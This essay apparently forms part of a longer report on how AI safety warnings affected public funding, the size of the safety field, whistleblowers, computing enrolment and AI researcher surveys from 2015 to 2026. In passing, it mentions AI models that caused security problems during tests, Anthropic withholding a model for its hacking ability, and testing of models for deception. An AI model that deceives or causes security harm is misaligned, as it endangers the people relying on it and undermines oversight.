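In December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, the AI Council, a panel of outside experts that advised the British government, sent ministers a memo about foundation models, which are trained on huge amounts of data and can do many different tasks. The memo urged rapid action to build national capability in these models, according to the council's *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023). *AI Council*, a list of the council's work, says the council wrote to the science minister that month to request a plan to "secure advantage" in large language models.

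The UK government announced an AI taskforce on 13 March 2023, in an update of its foreign and security policy. Officials cited ChatGPT and Google's rival chatbot Bard as evidence of what the technology could do, and wanted the taskforce to advance "UK sovereign capability". They mentioned no danger from AI in this passage, which came in a chapter on gaining an advantage over competitors. In the same chapter, they gave China's growing military, economic and technological power as one reason Britain's position in science was harder to maintain. Two days later the Budget included about £900 million for a very fast "exascale" supercomputer and the AI Research Resource, a shared computing facility for researchers.

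The UK government announced the £100 million on 24 April in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Ministers predicted faster economic growth, better public services and a place for Britain among the world leaders in AI. The taskforce was to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with pilot projects within six months. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, also said the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of such systems, because people and businesses had to trust AI before they would adopt it.

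Ministers made this commitment five weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have caused it. The pause letter could have influenced the size of the sum, which ministers announced a month after the letter. But they had already decided to have a taskforce, and the spending they promised in April had little to do with what the letter's signatories wanted.

The purpose of the money changed over the next two months. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei to discuss the "safe and responsible" development of AI (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). Their joint statement listed risks from disinformation to "existential threats", The National (2023) reported. This was the first time Sunak had publicly acknowledged an existential threat from AI, according to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk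 Of AI*, and the government had until then been generally positive about AI. All three executives signed the extinction statement six days later.

On 18 June the government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* repeats the £100 million figure from April, but now describes safety research as a key focus for the coming months. Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April that warned against a race to "God-like AI". This public warning may have mattered, because ministers could tell from it what sort of chair they would be getting. They also had other reasons to want Hogarth, who had backed AI companies and co-written an annual report on the field since 2018.

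The taskforce still had goals besides safety. In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its work on risk, according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), but it was also supposed to strengthen British AI and find uses for AI in the public sector. Those two jobs went back to the technology department in November, when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

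Ministers counted the taskforce's entire £100 million when they said in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country. They did not say how much had gone to pilots or other work. If the taskforce had originally meant to spend £25 million on safety research and ended up spending £75 million, the change of purpose would have added £50 million to AI safety funding, but the total would still have been £100 million.

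### What ministers and advisers said had moved them

Donelan wrote in November 2023 that the release of ChatGPT was "a Sputnik moment for humanity", though Sputnik was a rival's achievement and ChatGPT was a technology "of our own creation". She credited the technology with changing the government's mind.

Clifford gave the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a similar explanation a week after the summit. He said Sunak had seen in the summer that existing systems surprised even their creators, that much more expensive ones were coming, and that nobody could predict what those could do. He called this period "the calm before the storm" but insisted it was "not a doom and gloom story". Clifford was in a good position to know, since TIME reports that he had helped design the taskforce that spring. His explanation did not mention either open letter.

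In a *New York Times* article of May 2026, reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak traced the institute to the Downing Street meeting with the three executives. He remembered them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for jobs and national security. The meeting cannot have produced the £100 million, which the government had announced a month earlier. But its timing fits the change of purpose, because it came between the April announcement, which was mostly about growth, and the June one, which was mostly about safety.

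Advisers inside government may also have mattered more than either letter. Nitarshan Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, so he joined some months before ChatGPT's release. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024), he worked on the institute, the summit and the AI Research Resource. He therefore helped build up both Britain's safety research and its computing power, and presumably did not see them as competing causes.

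These accounts have weaknesses. Like donors, politicians have reason to play down the influence of publicity. The executives who spoke to Sunak in private on 24 May also signed a public statement on 30 May, so it is difficult to separate the effects of the meeting and the statement. The statement may also have made it easier for Sunak to hold a summit about catastrophic risks without seeming eccentric, which could have affected the next funding decision. In November 2023 the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. Both statements came before this promise, but so did the meeting, the summit and a year of rapid progress in AI.

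### The United States and other countries

US government programmes on AI safety also predate the pause letter. The National Science Foundation asked for proposals on self-monitoring AI in 2015, and in February 2023 it announced a $20 million programme on the safety of machine-learning systems. Part of that $20 million came from two established private donors, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, rather than from the government.

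The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a part of the Commerce Department that mostly writes technical standards. In March 2024 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced up to $10 million for it. Britain has a far smaller economy, but its £100 million was more than ten times as much.

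Other governments followed, and The Star lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. In 2024, Canada promised C$50 million over five years. The European Union set up an AI Office that year, but its main job is to enforce the EU's AI law, so its budget is a poor measure of spending on safety research.

This spread happened partly through officials talking to each other. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the next year. An Australian who had helped arrange the visit told the *New York Times* that the British institute had become a template. If so, the 2023 statements could have influenced Australia's decision only indirectly, through any effect they had in Britain.

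### The change of names in 2025

Political support for the word "safety" weakened early in 2025. At an AI summit in Paris on 11 February, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. On 14 February, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025)).

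In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute's new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), ministers presented this work as a condition for economic growth, as Donelan had in April 2023.

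The government had been moving towards security before Vance spoke, though the timing suggests that pleasing Washington may have been part of the motive. Sims's article in *Security Matters* magazine, which still calls the institute by its old name, reports £8.22 million of initial public money for a Laboratory for AI Security Research.

Ministers also said that the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a change of policy, since in 2023 the government had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the subjects the institute would test for. Clifford had also told MPs that he considered unacceptable bias a safety risk. The change gave researchers who worked on bias more reason to worry than those who worked on weapons or loss of control.

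The UK government continued to fund the institute's work after the renaming. On 5 March 2025, less than three weeks later, it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund under the institute for outside researchers working on subjects such as preventing misuse. The AI Security Institute now reports more than £15 million in grant funding. In June, the finance ministry's Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. This was part of £2 billion for AI, which Highways Magazine says covers 2026–27 to 2029–30. If spread evenly over those four years, the institute's share would be about £60 million a year.

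The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, which removed "safety" from its name as well. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the same sum Schumer had announced two years earlier. Officials' hostility to warnings evidently didn't close the centre or cut the amount Congress allowed it. But a friendlier administration might have asked for much more, in which case the centre would have missed out on funding even though its budget stayed flat.

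### Budgets and plans in 2026

Members of Congress came to see the American centre's budget as too small. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give the centre a permanent legal basis and rename it again as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody knew what the right number was. The committee's chairman also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill by arguing over it.

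An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money in a separate law. It had not done so for fiscal 2027 by late November. Agencies were running on stopgap funding that ends on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

The *New York Times* put the British institute's government backing at £360 million by May 2026. This is probably a total over several years rather than an annual budget, since the £100 million of 2023 and the £240 million of 2025 add up to £340 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) records that the government added another £120 million in October.

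| Date | Recipient | Sum | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2023 | British taskforce | £100m | mixed purposes, later mainly safety | UK government |
| Nov 2023 | AI Safety Institute | 2024–25 level | yearly to 2030, if still needed | UK government |
| Mar 2025 | Challenge Fund | £5m | grants to outside researchers | UK government |
| Jun 2025 | AI Security Institute | £240m | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Civil Service World |
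| Fiscal 2026 | US centre | up to $10m | one year | Roll Call |
| Jun 2026 | US centre | $20m a year | 2027–2032, in a bill only | Roll Call |
| Oct 2026 | AI Security Institute | £120m | on top of earlier funding | HM Treasury |

Recent events seem to explain the latest British increase better than open letters do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* also connects the October funding with incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had caused security problems during tests. Ministers can cite such incidents, which the signatories of 2023 could not.

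Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos was also a kind of public warning. Ministers may have found it more convincing than a signed statement because the company gave up sales to make it. HM Treasury gave a broader case for the October package, saying that the country would see the economic benefits of AI only if infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber and biological threats, and that better protection would give investors confidence.

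How much of the package counts as safety money depends on how safety is defined. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the listed items at £621 million, of which £415 million, or two thirds, goes to security. But most of that £415 million pays for using AI to detect diseases, develop medical countermeasures or find weaknesses in computer systems, which would be useful even if AI itself were harmless. The clearest safety spending is the £120 million for the institute, about a fifth of the total.

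Warnings about jobs also brought in some money. The same package includes £10 million a year to study how AI will change work, which the Treasury described as a response to workers' concerns about being replaced. The sum is small, but the government linked it to a public fear more directly than it had linked the 2023 taskforce to fear of extinction.

### Spending on capabilities over the same years

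In March and April 2023, the British government promised about nine times as much for computing as for its taskforce. In the 2025 Spending Review, the institute received 12 per cent of the £2 billion for AI. The rest included a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies.

Other British commitments also exceed the institute's budget. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, has set aside £1.6 billion for AI from 2026 to 2030, its biggest area of investment (UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*). A minister told the House of Lords about a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new kinds of chip, and promised continued support for the institute and for alignment research (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). These sums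 should not be added together, because some of UK Research and Innovation's money is for projects it will carry out for the technology department.

Safety spending is not always distinguishable from capability spending. In March 2026 a member of the Lords asked what the government was doing for start-ups that worked on AI safety. The minister's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026), began with the £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which is meant to create "national AI champions". Some of those champions might make safety products, but the minister did not say how many.

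The British government divided its money more evenly than investors and donors did in 2025, when their ratio was roughly 1,000 to 1. Its plan that year gave everything other than the institute about seven times as much as the institute, and part of that went to university courses and public services.

The American government's spending is closer to that of the investors. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). This is 500 times the safety centre's budget for one year, and would still be 50 times as much per year if spread over ten years. The comparison leaves out defence and any safety work in other agencies, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

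These budgets show no sign that warnings slowed public spending on capabilities. Britain's clearest interruption came in August 2024, when the new Labour government shelved the exascale supercomputer. Ministers said the previous government had promised it without providing the money, and they revived the project the following year. In the United States, the White House pledged its $5 billion for AI while expecting total federal research funding to fall in 2027. AI was gaining funding relative to other sciences after three years of warnings from some of the best-known people in the field. It might have gained faster without them, but no minister or member of Congress quoted in these records cited fear of AI as a reason to spend less on computing or research.

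Some officials used safety as a reason to spend more on AI research. The UK government gave its new institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, so the same computers served safety work and other AI research. More recently, it offered up to £40 million over six years for a Fundamental AI Research Lab, arguing that if British researchers made the breakthroughs, they could make sure "our values are baked in from the outset". In Congress, Obernolte argued for a national computing facility partly because academics needed it to develop "safe and trustworthy AI". The House science committee approved the bill for the facility by 29 votes to none.

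### China as a reason to spend

Vance's speech in Paris and the White House's July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, presented AI as a contest that the United States had to win, mainly against China. DARPA had used competition from Japan in much the same way to get money from Congress in the 1980s. British ministers took a milder line. They mentioned China's rise in March 2023, but they have usually argued for "sovereign" AI on the grounds that Britain depends too much on foreign suppliers, most of them American. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain could not afford "to rely entirely on technology built overseas", and the Treasury added £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund.

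People who make the rivalry claim often answer warnings by saying that China would not slow down if the West did. But Clifford told MPs that China's existing rules on AI were "much more stringent than anything we have in the west", partly because a government that restricts speech has to restrict chatbots. He added that he was not an expert on the subject. Strict rules about what a chatbot may say also do not necessarily limit how powerful a model a company can train.

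China also attended the 2023 summit and signed its declaration, which covered catastrophic risks. The British government left China out of the session where Western companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. Clifford said this was because China and the West did not share values or cooperate on security, and their AI companies served separate markets. Rivalry therefore limited their cooperation on safety, even though both sides agreed there was a danger.

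Rivalry may also have helped a safety body survive in Washington. The 2025 plan assigned the renamed American centre to test advanced models for national security risks and to examine Chinese models. The administration disliked talk of AI safety, but it had a use for the centre's expertise in testing AI systems.

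## Hiring and careers

Much of the money that donors and governments have put into AI safety pays salaries, and the number of people doing the work has grown, although people disagree about whom to count. It is harder to tell whether public warnings brought them in. Some people who raised concerns inside AI companies have lost their jobs or put their savings at risk. Executives now argue that warnings about jobs are keeping students out of computing.

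### How many people work on AI safety

The closest thing to a count of the field's workers in 2015 is the Future of Life Institute's grants competition, which attracted about 300 applications and funded 37 projects. Many of the grants paid less per year than one graduate student was likely to cost, so these figures don't count full-time workers.

Later estimates go through the field organisation by organisation. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 forum post, guessed the number of full-time equivalents at each (two people at half time make one) and added them up. The total was about 400, of whom 300 did technical research and the rest worked on policy and similar subjects. Readers disputed individual entries, and the figure for the research group Epoch fell from 10 to 4.

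The same author's update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counts about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, nearly three times the earlier total. Part of the growth may come from a more thorough search, though one reader objected that the update still missed dozens of organisations. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a reference site, cites a much higher estimate by 80,000 Hours of "several thousand people", which includes more researchers at universities and large AI companies. Donations in 2025 were about $570 million, or more than $500,000 for each of the 1,100 people in the narrower count. Some of that money pays for computers or covers several years, but the figure still suggests that the narrower count misses many people.

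Training programmes have kept expanding in 2026. MATS, a fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. It trained more than 450 people in its first three and a half years (*Apply to MATS 9.0*). Its summer 2026 cohort was its largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS). The programme is moving to three cohorts a year (*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*), which would train 360 people annually if each were that size.

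The number of MATS fellows depends on how many mentors and how much money the program can find, so it is a poor measure of how many people want to join. The number of applications would be a better measure, but even a surge in the summer of 2023 would be hard to interpret, because GPT-4 had just come out and large technology companies had been laying off staff. Some applicants would have been worried about extinction, some excited by the technology, and some out of work.

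### What drew them in

The 2023 statements cannot explain why the first 400 people joined, because those people had already joined by 2022. Later arrivals might have come because of the statements, but the available surveys don't cover their reasons for joining. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes a voluntary survey from the third quarter of 2025 in which 123 former fellows reported where they worked, what they had published and how MATS had helped them. Successful alumni were more likely to answer. An earlier evaluation covered 72 people from the first four cohorts, and 63 per cent said they had found research collaborators through the programme (Longterm Wiki). Personal contacts evidently matter to people once they have arrived, but that doesn't show why they applied.

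The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) comes closer to measuring the effect of a public warning, because it asked students about the exact wording of the 2023 extinction statement. About 40 per cent agreed with it, and students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree than those who had not (p = 0.005). The class may have persuaded them, or worried students may have been keener to take it. Either way, the result is weak evidence against Andrew Ng's complaint that fear of extinction puts young people off AI. The survey does not show how many students stayed away from the field because of that fear, or how many of the worried ones went on to work on safety.

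Concern about AI has also become harder to separate from pay as a motive for working on safety. In 2015, an academic who took up AI safety got a small grant, and colleagues were puzzled by the choice. A safety researcher at a leading AI company can now earn far more than a university lecturer, and MATS gives its fellows funding and housing. Someone may sincerely fear AI and also like the salary, but if a survey asked for a single motive, they would probably name the fear.

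### Safety researchers inside the leading companies

Some critics of the AI safety movement, and some people in it, think that concern about AI's dangers leads people to work for the companies that build the most capable systems. People who left OpenAI partly over safety founded Anthropic, for example. Similarly, a student who reads that AI could cause human extinction may join a fellowship, learn to do machine-learning research, and take a job at the company whose product raised the concern.

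MATS says that 80 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that more than 200 are at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the British AI Security Institute, the research institute RAND, and several nonprofits. MATS gives one total for all of these employers, so it is unclear how many work at companies. About 10 per cent of the same alumni, possibly including some already counted, co-founded safety or security organisations that are still active, such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Anthropic's Alignment Science team was among the mentors in summer 2026, so some fellows train with a possible employer.

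Even the highest possible number of people working on AI safety would be small compared with companies that have thousands of employees. Headcount may understate their contribution, though, because safety work can make a product more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to produce the kind they prefer, came partly from researchers who wanted machines to follow human intentions. OpenAI later used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

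The argument against worrying about this is that the companies would hire somebody anyway, and it is better if that person cares about safety. Jaan Tallinn makes the same argument about investment, and both versions work only if the companies could easily have found someone else. The enormous salaries AI companies are willing to pay suggest that the best researchers are scarce, but most MATS graduates are at the start of their careers and may be easier to replace. The evidence on where trainees go therefore shows that safety training can lead to jobs at AI companies, but not whether this speeds up AI development.

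### What speaking out has cost

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, wrote a paper with several colleagues on the risks of large language models. They warned about bias, energy use and training data too large to document. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said that otherwise she would work out a date to leave. In December Google ended her employment immediately, and she said it had fired her.

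Google said it had accepted Timnit Gebru's resignation. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, wrote that her paper was submitted for review one day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that it left out recent work on reducing the problems it described. Her managers also objected to an email in which she had told colleagues to stop wasting effort on the company's diversity programmes. Thousands of people inside and outside Google signed a protest. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Gebru's team, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

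Gebru's dispute with Google was about publication, management and race as well as the dangers of AI, so her warning alone does not explain why she lost her job. But Google had hired her to study such harms, and that did not protect her when she wrote about a technology it meant to sell. A year later she founded her own research institute with $3.7 million from foundations, which few junior researchers could have done. For them the more useful lesson may have been that a company can delay a paper before anyone outside has read it.

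Geoffrey Hinton left Google on much gentler terms in the spring of 2023. He had worked there since the auction of his start-up a decade earlier, and told *The New York Times* that he had left so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He then clarified that he had not left to criticise Google, which he thought had "acted very responsibly", but to talk about the dangers without considering how it affected the company. Google thanked him and said it remained committed to a responsible approach. Hinton was 75, rich and one of the most honoured people in his field, and he had been thinking of retiring anyway, so his case is weak evidence of what an ordinary employee risks by speaking out. But he had been holding back out of consideration for his employer, which shows that staff may do so even when a company does not threaten them.

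In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI had to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or disclose the agreement, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, even though his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

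Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents he had signed that contained similar powers. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms. Kokotajlo had been prepared to give up the money but did not have to. He later founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that assessed Anthropic's training delay in 2026.

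This is the clearest of the three cases, because the terms were in writing and applied even to people who had quarrelled with no one. Nobody knows how many former employees would have spoken without them. For years, when people left OpenAI without complaint, outsiders could not tell whether they were satisfied or had signed. Jan Leike, who had led the company's work on controlling future systems, did speak that month, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and was working at Anthropic before the month ended. Competition for staff can thus protect a well-known critic, at least one whose complaint is about a particular company, but an employee who thinks no company should build such systems has fewer places to work.

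In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking AI companies to stop punishing people who disclosed risks. All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. OpenAI said it agreed debate was important and pointed to its anonymous hotline for staff. California has since passed a law protecting employees of the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers, but it does not clearly cover talking to a newspaper.

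Employees were still speaking anonymously in November 2026. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

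OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed one model's initial training to improve security. Not all the concern was anonymous. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe", but he was quoting an essay by his own chief executive. Giving a warning is presumably easier when the boss has just given the same one, and the employees who doubted their executives stayed anonymous. Mills does not report any dismissals or resignations over the matter.

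### Whether job warnings scare students away

Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks the greater harm is to people who never enter the field. In an interview in the spring of 2026, he said it would be "hurtful" if warnings convinced young graduates not to become software engineers and the United States then needed more engineers than ever (Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*). He called it ridiculous to scare people into thinking that AI would eliminate half of entry-level jobs. He didn't name anyone, but Dario Amodei had predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within about five years.

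Huang has himself discouraged people from learning to code. In February 2024 he told an audience in Dubai that the usual advice to have children study computer science was almost exactly wrong, because his industry's job was to make computers that nobody had to program. He meant this as a promise, but a teenager choosing a degree could reasonably have drawn the same conclusion from it as from Amodei's warning.

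Radiology is the most commonly cited precedent for Huang's argument. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In a national survey of Canadian medical students published in 2019, about a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said anxiety about AI would keep them from considering it.

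The profession still grew. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016, and American training programmes were offering a record number of places. Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images, which is one part of the job. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The episode supports Huang's points that a famous forecast can change what students say they will do and that it can be badly early. It does not support the idea that such a forecast causes a shortage. Hospitals were short of radiologists mainly because they were ordering more scans, and other applicants could take the places that nervous students gave up. The episode also does not show how much of the job the far more capable systems of 2026 will take over.

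Enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4 per cent at American four-year colleges, 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges and 10.4 per cent among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, and enrolment in health degrees at four-year colleges rose 6.2 per cent. These figures are preliminary, but computing enrolment at four-year colleges had already fallen 8.1 per cent the previous autumn, from about 659,700 to 606,100 (The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*).

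Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that 16 per cent of students surveyed in October 2025 said they had already changed their field of study because of AI. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026), drawing on the same research, reports that 70 per cent of technology students had thought at least a fair amount about changing. The respondents came from an opt-in online panel, and the survey didn't ask which way they had moved. Students who cited AI may have been responding to a warning from Amodei, but they may also have tried a coding agent or watched an older friend struggle to find work.

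*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the largest American payroll provider and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for changes at individual firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) found that the number of programmers of all ages was still growing, but about 3 per cent a year more slowly than before ChatGPT.

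Huang cited job-listing data as evidence that demand for software engineers was rising. Listings were up 15 per cent by October, but senior and AI-related roles led the recovery, while young developers' employment was down 20 per cent (Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026)). Students deciding whether to start a computing degree care more about the fall in young developers' employment. Not every study finds this damage, and TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) describes one whose results conflict with Stanford's. Students can still be discouraged while the evidence is mixed, and Fortune (2026) interprets the change in enrolment as a response to seeing their peers struggle.

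The warnings and the loss of junior jobs came at the same time, and both happened because AI got better at writing code. The evidence would look much the same if enrolment had fallen by 12 per cent without any warnings. Jacob Light, the Stanford economist whose course data first showed the decline, lists five possible causes, including the weak market for junior developers, poorer preparation in mathematics, changes linked to immigration, and the growth of data science as a separate subject. He says it is not possible to separate their effects with the data. Some of the apparent loss also comes from students who still study computing but are counted under other subjects. Northwestern University has fewer computer science majors, yet the department is trying to hire three more professors because so many students from other subjects want to learn about AI (ABC News' *AI boom means everyone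 wants to dabble in computer science* (2026)).

Enrolment patterns across subjects suggest that the job market, more than general fear of AI, explains the fall in computer science enrolment. General fear should have put students off every degree that leads to jobs exposed to AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, in *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI*, grouped degrees by how much of their graduates' usual work AI could do, and found that enrolment in the most exposed group was 8 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2017. Computer science had dropped, but engineering and business, which are also highly exposed, had grown. Amodei's prediction covered junior office jobs of all kinds, so on its own it should have reduced business enrolment too. This evidence isn't conclusive, because public predictions about programmers had been more specific and more frequent than those about accountants.

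In an experiment reported in *ChatGPT and the Labor Market*, Huseynov (2023) gave 716 American students either hopeful or gloomy excerpts from the same magazine article about AI and work. Before and after reading, the students estimated their chances of starting on more than $59,600 a year, the median for graduates. The gloomy excerpts lowered these estimates by about 10 per cent on average and the hopeful ones by about 4 per cent, while the salaries students expected hardly changed in either group. The gloomy excerpts' extra effect was larger among students outside science and technology. The exercise took about four minutes, and Huseynov did not include a group that read nothing or check whether any students changed course. The experiment shows that a warning can lower students' confidence, but not that it reduces enrolment in computing.

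AI can also change young people's plans without a public warning. In Switzerland, Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter found a strong and lasting drop in searches for apprenticeships after ChatGPT's launch, with large differences between occupations.

Two planned experiments should give better evidence. Huang, Mao and Shi (2026), in *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, will give some classrooms information about AI's effects on future jobs and give others general advice about choosing a degree. Chuan (2026), in *Adapting to AI*, will run a similar experiment with undergraduates at a large American state university, then track their course records, degrees and later employment.

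## Standing among researchers and the dispute with AI ethics

A graduate who takes up AI safety still needs professors, reviewers and hiring committees to accept it as serious computer science. In 2009 the AAAI panel wanted to tell the public that a large-scale loss of control was unlikely. In autumn 2023, 70 per cent of the AI researchers who answered a survey question about safety research thought society should give it more priority. But in another team's 2024 survey, only about 3 per cent of researchers named extinction or a similar catastrophe as their greatest worry about AI.

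### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked authors from leading AI conferences how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". It defined this research as work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems", as opposed to improving their capabilities. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 49 per cent of 167 researchers wanted it prioritised more in 2016, 68 per cent of 263 in 2022, and 70 per cent of 1,329 in 2023.

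With samples of these sizes, the 19-point rise between the first two surveys is about twice the margin of error, so it is probably real. The two-point rise after that could easily be chance. Only the last survey, in October 2023, came after the pause letter and the extinction statement, so nearly all the measured change came before either of them. The comparison may understate the growth in support, because a researcher who wanted more safety research in 2016 but thought by 2023 that there was enough would have stopped answering "more".

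Other answers in the same survey are less encouraging for the field. AI Impacts gave respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced machine may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in AI, and most thought it harder than other problems, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now. More than half also said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

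The 3 per cent figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed researchers who had written AI preprints and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the written answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk made up 3.4 per cent, and the team called this low share a corrective to AI safety's focus on "long-term, speculative risks".

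The table compares the two surveys. Some of the details come from AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

| | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | about 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Started the survey | 15% of those invited | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 14% | 5.3% |
| Payment | $50 | none |
| Answers to the question | 1,329 | 3,718 |
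| Result | 70% want more priority for safety research | 3.4% worry most about existential risk |

The same person can easily belong to both the 70 per cent and the large majority who put something else first. For example, a researcher might think AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction and be certain that it is already spreading false news. She could name misinformation as her main worry and still want more safety research, especially as AI Impacts defined safety research broadly enough to include work against misinformation.

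Asking people for only one worry also makes each concern look less common than it is. Only 4.5 per cent of the London team's respondents put bias first, but this doesn't mean that AI researchers don't care about bias. The team also had separate categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears, and human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 12 per cent of respondents, because one answer could go into several categories, and not all of those respondents had extinction in mind.

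In both surveys, researchers were more concerned about false information than about a catastrophe caused by AI itself. When AI Impacts asked how much concern 11 possible problems deserved, 86 per cent chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. On this evidence, most AI researchers approve of work on AI's dangers, but few treat extinction as the main reason for it.

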